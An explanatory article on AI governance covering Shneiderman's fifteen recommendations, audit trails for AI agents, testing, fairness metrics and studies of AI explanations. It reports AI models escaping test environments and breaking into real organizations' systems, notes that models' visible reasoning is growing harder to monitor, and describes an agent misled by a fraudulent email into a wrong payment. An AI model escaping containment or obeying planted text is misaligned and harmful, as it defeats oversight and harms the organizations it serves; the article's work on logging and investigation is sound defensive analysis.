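# Governance structures for safe AI: reliable systems, safety culture and independent oversight

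## The proposal and the terms it uses

Governance structures for AI are the practices and bodies that determine who checks an AI system, when, and with what power. They complement technical research on AI safety, which is about making the systems themselves behave well. Examples include a test that a team must run before release, a monthly meeting about what went wrong, an outside auditor, and a government agency. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, think that AI needs a full set of these structures. They also think that older industries already use most of them, such as flight recorders in aviation, review boards in hospitals, audits in accounting, and the conditions insurers attach to covering a building.

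In 2020, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who founded the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab in 1983, published a detailed proposal with 15 recommendations for teams, organizations and whole industries. The recommendations are based on a design approach he calls human-centered AI, in which designers seek both high automation and high human control, and judge a system by how well it serves people.

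### From principles to instructions

By 2021 governments, companies and institutes had produced more than 400 policy documents on responsible AI. Most of them state similar principles: privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness and human control. Shneiderman does not object to any of these, but he argues that an engineer can agree with them all and still not know what to do before a release. An engineer who accepts the principle of fairness, for example, may not know which tests to run, on whose data, or who may stop the launch if the results are bad. Managers who must set budgets and regulators who must write rules have the same problem. "Ethics are fine", he said in VentureBeat's *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must*, but the question now is what to do, and the effort should grow with the risk.

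The complaint still applies. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a survey of the field's foundations, lists putting values into practice as an open difficulty and adds that the principles conflict with each other. More personalization usually means less privacy, for example, and a list of principles doesn't specify how much of one to trade for the other.

Shneiderman's proposal began with an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2016. It called for independent oversight of algorithms, meaning review by people who do not answer to those whose work they review. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides of a London lecture, divided this oversight by timing. Reviewers would examine plans before anyone builds the system and monitor it while it runs, with the Federal Reserve as the model for monitoring.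 They would also investigate after a failure, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a crash. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared the review of plans to the checks on a new house, where a zoning board looks at the drawings and an inspector later visits before anyone may move in. He also wanted a National Algorithms Safety Board, an idea that Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* brought to a wider public.

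All of that concerned outsiders, but in February 2020 *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) added two inner layers by tying each of three goals to a different group of people. Systems become reliable through the technical practices of those who build them, safe through the way managers run the organization, and trustworthy through independent oversight. The full list of recommendations followed that October in a journal article, "Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice". A short summary appeared in August 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. The book *Human-Centered AI*, which Oxford University Press published early in 2022, has six chapters on governance.

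### The fifteen recommendations

The numbering below is that of Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*. The right-hand column puts each item in plain words.

| Level and goal | Recommendation | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Team: reliable systems | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Keep a protected record of what the system and its operators did, so that investigators can reconstruct events |
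| | 2. Software engineering workflows | Adapt the usual steps of building software to machine learning, with more work on users' needs and on data |
| | 3. Verification and validation testing | Test on benchmark tasks, with data from each setting of use |
| | 4. Bias testing to enhance fairness | Check whether results are worse for some groups of people |
| | 5. Explainable user interfaces | Let people see and explore why the system gives the results it gives |
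| Organization: safety culture | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | Leaders state the commitment often and pay for it |
| | 7. Hiring and training oriented to safety | Write safety into job notices and rehearse recovery from failures |
| | 8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses | Collect reports of trouble, including trouble that ended well |
| | 9. Internal review boards for problems and future plans | Hold regular meetings of a standing group that examines failures and plans |
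| | 10. Alignment with industry standard practices | Join the bodies that write standards, and follow the results |
| Industry: trustworthy certification | 11. Government interventions and regulation | Agencies set rules and enforce them |
| | 12. Accounting firms conduct external audits | Outside firms examine AI projects much as they examine accounts |
| | 13. Insurance companies compensate for AI failures | Insurers pay for harm and set conditions for cover |
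| | 14. Non-governmental and civil society organizations | Campaign groups develop ideas and press companies to fix products |
| | 15. Professional organizations and research institutes | Experts draft voluntary standards and study what works |

The 2020 version lists government as number 11, one of five overseers at the industry level, alongside accountants and insurers. In his keynote slides, *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2022) moves government to a fourth level of its own, as number 15, and the other four overseers each move up a place. His project page, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a June 2021 talk that already separated government regulation from independent oversight, although the magazine summary two months later kept the old arrangement.

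The move matters even though the total stays at 15. An insurer can refuse cover and an auditor can refuse to sign, but neither can forbid a company to sell a product, and a voluntary standards body has even less power. A scheme that lists the state as one overseer among several leaves open who acts when the others fail.

Some of the terms in the table are used loosely in everyday speech. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a set limit, though legal definitions vary. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Shneiderman wants both reported because the same fault can produce either one, depending on luck. An audit checks a company's systems, practices and claims against evidence, and it is external when an outside body does the checking. Certification is a recognized body's formal statement that a product or organization meets a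 stated standard.

An audit trail is a record, and an audit is an inspection that may draw on it. A later paper on independent audits, with Shneiderman as second author, combines the two in one design. According to *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, a page from UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute where he holds an appointment, the team wants companies to assess risks in advance and keep audit trails detailed enough for forensic work after a failure. It also wants someone to enforce the safety requirements.

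### Automation and control as separate dimensions

A scheme of boards and audits needs a theory of design because it assumes that somebody can act on what the boards and auditors find. If every gain in automation took some control away from people, then the more capable the system, the less anyone could do about an unfavorable report.

Many engineers did think of automation and human control as a trade-off. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale that became standard. It runs from the human doing everything without help to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. The six levels of self-driving that car makers use follow the same pattern. On a scale of this kind, a designer can add automation only by reducing human control. Shneiderman admits that he taught this view himself; in the first edition of his textbook, in 1986, he wrote of "balancing"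 the two.

His alternative is to draw two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. Shneiderman works through the case of a pump that gives pain medicine to a patient after surgery:

- With little automation and little control, a drip bag delivers a fixed dose.
- With more automation and still little control, a machine picks the dose from the time of day and from body sensors, which cannot feel the patient's pain.
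- With more control and little automation, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lockout of six to ten minutes, and a cap on the total over one to four hours, guard against an overdose.
- With both high, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and the device explains why there are limits. Staff in a hospital control center watch hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the audit trails.

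He thinks most complex and poorly understood tasks belong in the last design. But the patient with the simple trigger pump decides more about each dose than the patient with the more sophisticated one. Human control is high in the last design only if we count the patient and the hospital staff together, and the staff's share consists of monitoring, records and review, which are governance structures. In this example at least, the upper right corner of the diagram is partly a claim about the machine and partly a claim about the institution around it.

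Shneiderman thinks some products belong outside that corner. An airbag must fire before any person could decide, and someone learning the piano wants to play it themselves. He also marks danger zones at the far edges. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about the software that was pushing the nose down.

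The framework's main weakness is that neither axis has a unit of measurement. Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. He also leaves open two old problems, that people lose skills they no longer practise and stop paying attention when they seldom have to act. Both can leave people with less control than the diagram suggests. A supervisor with an override button but no recent practice would be placed near the top of the diagram, yet may be of little use in an emergency. The framework does establish that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, but tests with real operators are needed to show whether a given system avoids that trade-off.

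### Why "trustworthy", and who is responsible

The first version of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, dated 10 February 2020, bore the subtitle "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". Thirteen days later it had become "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". Shneiderman explains that people trust some systems that do not deserve it. Trust is an attitude of users, and good advertising can raise it. The same paper reports that critics worry the name "Autopilot" leads Tesla drivers to pay less attention. A trustworthy system deserves trust on the basis of evidence, and independent oversight is needed so that someone other than the seller examines that evidence.

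Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder. The book offers a scale for scoring trustworthiness, and Killoran and Park (2024) criticize the scale in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, an otherwise warm review in a business ethics journal. Many of its items are subjective, such as whether "fairness was tested". They fear that companies could fill in the form without doing the empirical work, and they would prefer incentives for testing before release to a score. Companies could also treat nearly every item in the table of recommendations as a box to tick.

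Shneiderman argues in the keynote slides that only humans are liable, legally and morally, and quotes the AI researchers Margaret Boden and Joanna Bryson in support. His position rests partly on a view about what computers are and partly on the expectation, already present in the 2017 lecture, that quality improves faster when everyone knows who will answer for a failure. He wants to end the "hold harmless" clauses found in many software contracts, under which the customer takes the product as it is and the developer escapes liability. Talk of an AI "teammate" troubles him for a similar reason. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, asks designers to drop the language of autonomous partners and speak of tools and appliances that people operate.

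### What others added

Shneiderman was one of 26 experts who spent 2021 agreeing on a research agenda for the field. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023), the resulting paper, makes governance and independent oversight the fifth challenge. The group restates the forms of oversight he described in 2016 and insists that no company should "mark its own homework". It adds labels on AI products, modelled on nutrition labels, and written records of who was consulted and whose objections were overruled. It also extends his levels of governance up to international legislation and down to individual choices. It considers the lower levels important because laws tend to come after the harm, while rules close to the daily work can anticipate it. The group is more cautious than Shneiderman about responsibility, holding that AI systems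 are not accountable at present, "though this could change in the future".

Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, supply an order that the list of 15 recommendations lacks, so a company can see where to start. Their model has five stages, from scattered individual efforts to an organization that routinely measures and improves its practice, and each stage has its own criteria and metrics. Formal governance begins at the third stage, and regular scores from ethics audits begin at the fourth. The model fills a gap, since Shneiderman had pointed to such models in 2020 but left them for later.

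There is little evidence that the model works. Most of Winby and Xu's metrics count activity, such as the share of staff with training or the number of compliance checks, and none of their key metrics counts failures or near misses. They present a scheduling tool at the Mayo Clinic and a staffing tool at IBM as applications of the model, but both accounts rely on publications from 2022 and 2023, before the model came out, and both organizations are at stage two. Nobody has yet shown that a company at stage five has fewer incidents than a company at stage two.

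The 2026 survey includes the 15 recommendations among the field's founding frameworks, although it describes the 2020 article as having four levels when it had three. Xu adds the "ecosystem" and society as separate levels of design, because a well-designed system inside a well-run company can still fail because of its interactions with other companies' systems or its effects on society.

These three works are weaker evidence of independent uptake than they may seem, because Wei Xu is an author of all three and Shneiderman is an author of the first. Xu thinks that current AI, which can take the initiative and adapt to its user, is both a tool and a possible collaborator. Xu wants designers to plan for that collaboration, provided humans lead it and keep the final say. Shneiderman also wants humans to lead and keep the final say, but would not treat AI as a collaborator.

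## Records of what an AI system did

Shneiderman's first recommendation is "a flight data recorder for every robot". According to a profile of his work in Research Features, the record should cover who designed, coded, tested and revised a system, as well as who did what with it afterwards.

### The aircraft recorder

An airliner carries two recorders, usually near the tail, where they are most likely to survive. The flight data recorder stores the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions. US rules require 88 kinds of measurement on newer large aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech and the sounds around them. Both have an armored memory unit that can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a 1,100 °C fire. A beacon sends out underwater pulses for at least 30 days to guide searchers.

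Few people may use a flight recorder's contents. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recorders. Federal law forbids the board to release the cockpit audio and allows it to publish only the relevant parts of the transcript. Airlines also review routine flight data to find risky habits. If the aviation regulator has approved an airline's program, it does not use the program's data to punish pilots unless an act was criminal or deliberate. Without such limits, pilots would have good reason to resist constant recording.

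The loss of Air France 447 shows how much an accident investigation can depend on recorded data. The Airbus fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died. It had sent 24 automatic maintenance messages in its last minutes, so the French investigation bureau, the BEA, soon knew that the speed readings had disagreed, but not how the pilots had responded. In May 2011 searchers brought up both recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres. The recordings showed that ice had blocked the speed sensors for about a minute and that the autopilot had switched itself off. One pilot then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and kept pulling for most of the fall while a stall warning sounded on and off. These findings shifted the explanation from a sensor fault largely to training, and the BEA recommended that pilots practise flying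 by hand at high altitude.

Even with both recorders, the BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been following guidance bars on his display, but the recorder did not store what that display showed. The BEA asked for future recorders to store that information.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible innovation at Oxford, applied the idea to robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They proposed that every robot continuously record its sensor readings and the relevant parts of its internal state. Otherwise, they argued, an investigator could not find out why a robot had hurt someone, or who should be held responsible. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, the kind that talk to people and keep them company. It describes a device or software module that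 securely records the robot's sensor readings, motor actions and control decisions.

Decisions are easy to record when a programmer wrote the rules for them. If a robot's program tells it to stop within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, the recorder can note that this rule applied. A language model has no such rules. It computes its next words from billions of numbers, and an investigator could learn very little from a copy of them. Engineers therefore record mainly the model's inputs, its outputs and what happens next.

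### What a log contains and who keeps it

An AI agent is a model together with software, often called a harness, that gives the model text to read and carries out its requests. These requests, such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill, are known as tool calls. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, points out that the harness is the natural place for a recorder. The harness handles every text before the model reads it and every tool call before it is carried out.

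The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends logging at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, document searches, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. Investigators will also want the exact model version, because a provider may replace a model at short notice, and a record of any human approval, including the details the approver saw. Darinor adds a snapshot of everything in the model's context when it acted.

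An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log, so the log belongs in storage that the agent cannot rewrite. Engineers can also make tampering visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. They compute the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the nth entry and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and recalculating that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 40 onward, so the company needs to deposit the latest one with an outsider at regular intervals. This protects entries only after the software has written them, so the check can't detect an entry that was false when written or was never written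 at all.

Retention periods vary widely. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps data from its developer interface for 30 days by default, and does not retain it for customers with a no-retention agreement. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The Act mostly states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after its sale. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

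The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a longer period, but for a different kind of record. Companies that sign it must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These files are not much help if the raw log was deleted before anyone noticed the incident. Aviation had a similar problem in January 2024, when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet. The voice recorder kept only two hours of audio, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the event. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25 hours.

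AI differs most from aviation in who can access the records. EU authorities can demand a provider's logs if they give reasons, but the company that runs the system usually holds the records and decides who sees them, even when its own conduct is in question.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a clerk at a furniture company tells an agent to pay invoice 2291, for £8,400, from a timber supplier. The agent searches the mailbox for payment details and finds an email announcing that the supplier has changed banks. It pays the new account. A week later the supplier asks where its money is, and the company discovers that a fraudster sent the email.

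A poor log might hold only two lines, the clerk's instruction and a report that the payment service returned "success". Both are true, but they explain almost nothing. *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？*, by the Taiwanese developer r00t4dog (2026), makes this point with a similar case and proposes seven kinds of record, linked by a shared task number. The table applies them to the payment and adds the snapshot of what the model read.

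| Question | Record that settles it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for what? | Request: the clerk's name, the instruction and the time |
| Was the agent allowed to pay? | Delegation: who gave permission, for what, up to what date |
| Which system acted? | Planning: the agent, its version and the payment it proposed |
| Where did the new account number come from? | Snapshot: the email, as the model received it |
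| Which rule let the payment through? | Decision: the version of the payment policy that the software applied |
| Did a person approve it? | Approval: the name, and a fingerprint of the exact payment approved |
| What did the bank receive? | Execution: the order as sent |
| Did the money move? | Outcome: the bank's reply |

Most of these records can come from checks that the company should be running anyway. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, Loosemore (2026) recommends that a service verify who sent an agent, whether the agent has permission for the exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. Anything unusual needs a fresh confirmation from the person who sent the agent, who gets a receipt afterwards. A confirmation step for new bank details might have stopped this payment, and would have left an approval record either way.

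Even a complete log leaves other questions unanswered. The log contains the email but does not establish who wrote it. An approval record shows that a manager clicked "yes", but not that the manager read the account number. Nobody can tell from the log why the model accepted the email as genuine.

An agent's own explanation of what it did is worth very little in a dispute, according to Neely (2026) in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*. The agent will sound confident, but its explanation is a new output that the model produces after the event. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text is better evidence because it comes first, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less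 reliable record of how they work.

Investigators can rerun the model, which the BEA could not do with a pilot. Because the model's outputs vary by chance, they can give it the same stored text a hundred times, then do the same with the email removed. If the model often pays the fraudster in the first set and never in the second, the email was very probably a cause. They can also change one sentence of the email at a time to see which one mattered. These tests require a full snapshot, and the provider must keep the old model available. They show what the model responded to, which is often enough to fix the fault, but they do not show how it arrived at the payment.

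### What developers should preserve

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of real organizations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal government responded in October with its most detailed guidance yet on securing such tests, though the guidance is voluntary.

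*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices. The fourth is to validate and secure the monitors, and the fifth is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. Some of the preparatory steps also affect how much evidence there will be. For example, developers should send any network traffic they allow through a monitored gateway and look for channels through which an agent could run a model unobserved. The document also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. This could reduce the evidence available, because discarding a machine after each run also deletes its logs unless someone has copied them elsewhere.

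The log also helps determine what kind of event took place, because the agencies count an unauthorized payment as a control incident only if nobody, including an attacker, instructed the agent to make it. In the furniture company's case, that depends on the wording of the email. More detailed rules may follow, as NIST's November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for "super intelligence").

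The policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organization GovAI, recommends that reporting laws specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The brief's main example is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents. Voluntary investigations produced useful lessons, but GovAI thinks the investigations were too limited and left important questions unanswered. The argument for a fixed list of data to preserve is strong even if every developer acts in good faith, because a company can't know before an incident what an investigator will need afterward.

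The brief also calls for more reliable agent attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to a particular agent. Within a company, several agents may share one account, in which case the log identifies only the account. Attribution is harder outside the company. Loosemore notes that some agents sign their requests, while others work through a customer's ordinary browser and may look exactly like the customer. The organization receiving those requests would then record the traffic accurately but attribute it to the customer. To prevent this, agents would have to carry an identifier, and the developer would need a log linking the identifier to a model, a run and a responsible person.

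### Privacy, volume and trade secrets

A more detailed log can do more damage if it leaks. Prompts routinely contain personal and confidential data, so the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep logging but to protect the logs as archives of sensitive data. Trent (2026) reports in *Agent Decision Logs Are Now an Attack Surface* that in October 2026 attackers reached agent decision logs at the software company Warp through one of its vendors. Warp said at most about 1% of its users were affected, which would be about 8,000 people if it has the 800,000 users it has claimed. It has not made clear whether the logs contained prompts, source code or passwords.

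r00t4dog suggests storing summaries or fingerprints of sensitive prompts, with strict rules on access and deletion. That reduces the harm from a leak, but it also removes evidence. If the furniture company had kept only a fingerprint of the fraudulent email, and someone had since deleted the original, nobody could find the sentence that misled the agent. A short retention period for full text, with a duty to freeze it as soon as anyone suspects an incident, seems a reasonable compromise. It fails for incidents that come to light late.

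The volume of records is a problem even for people with full access to them. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) worked with the record of a single test in which AI agents did AI research. It ran to almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read it. Language models can summarize such records, but the team warns that analysts then have so many choices in setting up the analysis that others may be unable to reproduce the result. The team's software links every label that a model assigns to its source in the transcript, so that a person can check it.

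Developers face the same difficulty while their systems are running. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing. According to Johnson, Painter gave the volume of data as the reason. The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone, but human reviewers can read only a small sample.

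Developers withhold some of the most useful material to protect trade secrets, because a full record may reveal their hidden instructions to the model or the design of its harness. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it did not show users the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Customers cannot log what the provider withholds, so a bank or hospital investigating its own agent may have to ask the developer for part of the evidence. The AI Act lets authorities see the logs but requires them to protect trade secrets. It does less for customers, who still depend on the developer's cooperation or the terms of a contract.

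## Testing and explanation before and during use

An audit trail is most useful for investigating something that has already gone wrong. Shneiderman's other four recommendations for teams should make such investigations rarer. They cover building the system, testing its performance, testing its fairness, and designing an interface that people can understand.

### Building from data

In machine learning, programmers choose examples instead of writing rules, and a training process derives the system's behavior from them, so faults in the examples carry over into the product. On the podcast Experiencing Data, Shneiderman mentions a hiring algorithm at Amazon that favored men. The algorithm had learned to do so from ten years of résumés, most of which came from men.

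In his summary in Communications of the ACM, he therefore asks teams to do more work before training starts. They should find out what users need, then collect, clean and label the data, and plot it to look for errors, gaps and odd clusters. A bank building a loan model might find that its records include hardly any self-employed applicants, or that one branch entered monthly incomes where the others entered yearly ones. Neither problem would produce an error message during training.

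Teams also depend on parts they did not build. Research Features lists chips, development tools, training data and web services among them, and a supplier can change any of these from one day to the next. For the many companies that now rent a language model instead of training their own, the most important part of the workflow may be a set of test cases they rerun whenever the provider changes the model.

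### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. A loan calculator that computes every monthly payment as specified passes verification, but it fails validation if customers mistake the monthly payment for the full cost.

Aircraft makers normally get their software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that demands thorough verification. Engineers write down each requirement, break it into more detailed ones, and link these to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. A reviewer can start from a requirement, such as a warning when the landing gear is still up at low altitude, and find the lines of code that produce the warning. The reviewer can also trace any line back to the requirement it serves. If a line serves no requirement, the engineers must remove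 it or justify it. For the most critical software, they must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Nobody can do this with a trained model. The bank wants its model to approve people who will repay, but it can't state the rule that identifies them, or it would program the rule. Training instead adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Each number affects many outputs, and no group of lines corresponds to "approve people who will repay". Reviewers can still trace the ordinary code around the model, but that code reveals little about whom the model will reject. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because a typical neural network performs the same multiplications for every applicant, and a single test case can therefore run nearly all of the code.

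Teams therefore have to rely on samples of behavior. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which lets a team compare models or versions. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, its true accuracy on cases of that kind is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Testing for rare failures takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 test cases drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, with no failures.

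The score also means little if the answers were in the model's training data. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) checked for this by giving GPT-4 the beginnings of their patient cases and asking it to continue them. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, which suggests that the model had not memorized the cases.

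Shneiderman wants separate data for each setting of use, because a model that works in one hospital or country may fail in another. The setting includes the people who use the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had the help of a language model. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Someone who had tested only the model would therefore have expected it to help the physicians much more than it did.

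Testing has to continue after release because the world changes. Shneiderman gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches. It did well at first, but its programmers had not anticipated changes in the search engine and in people's habits, and Google eventually withdrew it. He wants managers to have a control panel that displays what a system is doing and where it is failing. For a loan model, the most important figure on the panel would be the default rate, but borrowers may take years to default. In the meantime, the bank can watch for warning signs, such as a change in applicants' incomes.

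### A bias test with numbers

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, approved | 720 | 450 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, approved | 40 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Good applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |
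| Bad risks wrongly approved | 20% | 20% |

One common measure of fairness, demographic parity, compares approval rates, and the model fails it because the gap is 21 percentage points. The model passes another, equalized odds, which compares both kinds of error, because the gap is zero for each.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good applicants whom the model approves, and *f* the share of bad risks whom it approves. The approval rate is then *pt + (1 − p)f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is

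*(t − f)(p_A − p_B) = (0.9 − 0.2)(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21*

However the model is engineered, this can be zero only if the two groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the model approves good and bad risks equally often, so it is useless.

The bank could close the gap by approving 210 more people in group B. Only 50 of the rejected applicants in that group would repay, so at least 160 of the new borrowers would default. Or it could reject 210 more people in group A. At most 40 of them would have defaulted, so at least 170 people who would have repaid would be denied loans. Either way, the error rates would then differ between the two groups.

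Which measure the bank should use depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B repays less often because employers have long shut its members out of good jobs, equal error rates will carry that disadvantage into lending. But a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a rejection. Software toolkits can compute both measures in a second, but someone with authority still has to choose between them. Shneiderman recommends such toolkits as a start, along with involving the people affected. A form that records only that "fairness was tested", the kind of item Killoran and Park objected to, leaves out the measure used and the size of the gap.

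A real bank would also struggle to fill in the table, because it sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar borrowers, or it can lend to a small random sample of the people the model would reject and accept the losses.

### Exploring a decision in advance

When a bank rejects a mortgage application, it can send the applicant a list of reasons. If the bank uses a trained model, software can generate the list by estimating how much each input raised or lowered the result. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods. Shneiderman is not impressed with the results so far. On the podcast Experiencing Data, he said he had spent years looking for good interfaces for this kind of explanation and took a long time to find one.

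Shneiderman would prefer to prevent the confusion that makes people ask for an explanation. His examples are TurboTax, which leads people through a tax return step by step, and Amazon's checkout, where customers can go back and change any step. His 2021 slides contrast a written explanation of a mortgage decision with what he calls a prospective interface, which would let applicants vary the loan or the deposit and see the effect before they apply.

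*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes a working example, built on a model of how the factors in a decision influence each other. Its developers imagine bank advisors and insurance agents using it to go through options with clients. They tested it only on people aged 19 to 35, and they leave open how complex a model can become before non-experts stop understanding it. Complexity limits the whole approach. A mortgage model with a dozen inputs can have a dozen sliders, but a language model that reads a forty-page application has no such controls, and a user can do little more than reword the text and try again. Free exploration also shows dishonest applicants which false answer would get them the loan, so the bank has to check the inputs more carefully.

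### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Prospective interfaces mainly serve the person affected by a decision, but many explanations are meant for the employee who must decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Without an explanation, people often accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

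An explanation should help people judge an AI's answer, because they can reject the answer if they see that the reasoning is bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and 12 obscure questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, with or without an explanation, and half the answers were wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was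 right 60% of the time.

| Experiment | Right AI answers that people accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong AI answers that people rejected or corrected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, LSAT | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

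In the first two experiments, explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often. The small drop in how often people rejected wrong advice about car prices could be due to chance. Because the car advice was usually right, more agreement also meant more correct decisions. Participants still did worse than the AI in every condition, scoring between 61.8% and 66.9%, when accepting all of its advice would have given them 75%.

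The LSAT result is much better, even though people still missed more than half of the errors. A likely reason is that everything needed to check an LSAT argument is on the page. Someone who doesn't know the population of Brazil can't check an explanation that cites it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

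Two further results from Kim and colleagues fit this account. People relied less on the three wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Links to sources, without an explanation, raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 21.8% to 31.8%, although participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Adding an explanation to the links brought the share back down to 23.1%. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the absolute figures would probably be better for everyday questions.

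The format of an explanation also matters, and its effect can vary with people's experience of AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations most often misled participants without AI experience, who switched to a wrong AI suggestion 73.3% of the time. The figure was 36.9% among those with experience, who were misled more by bar charts than by text. The experimenters did not test these differences statistically, but the results suggest that a team can't choose a format by trying it on its own engineers.

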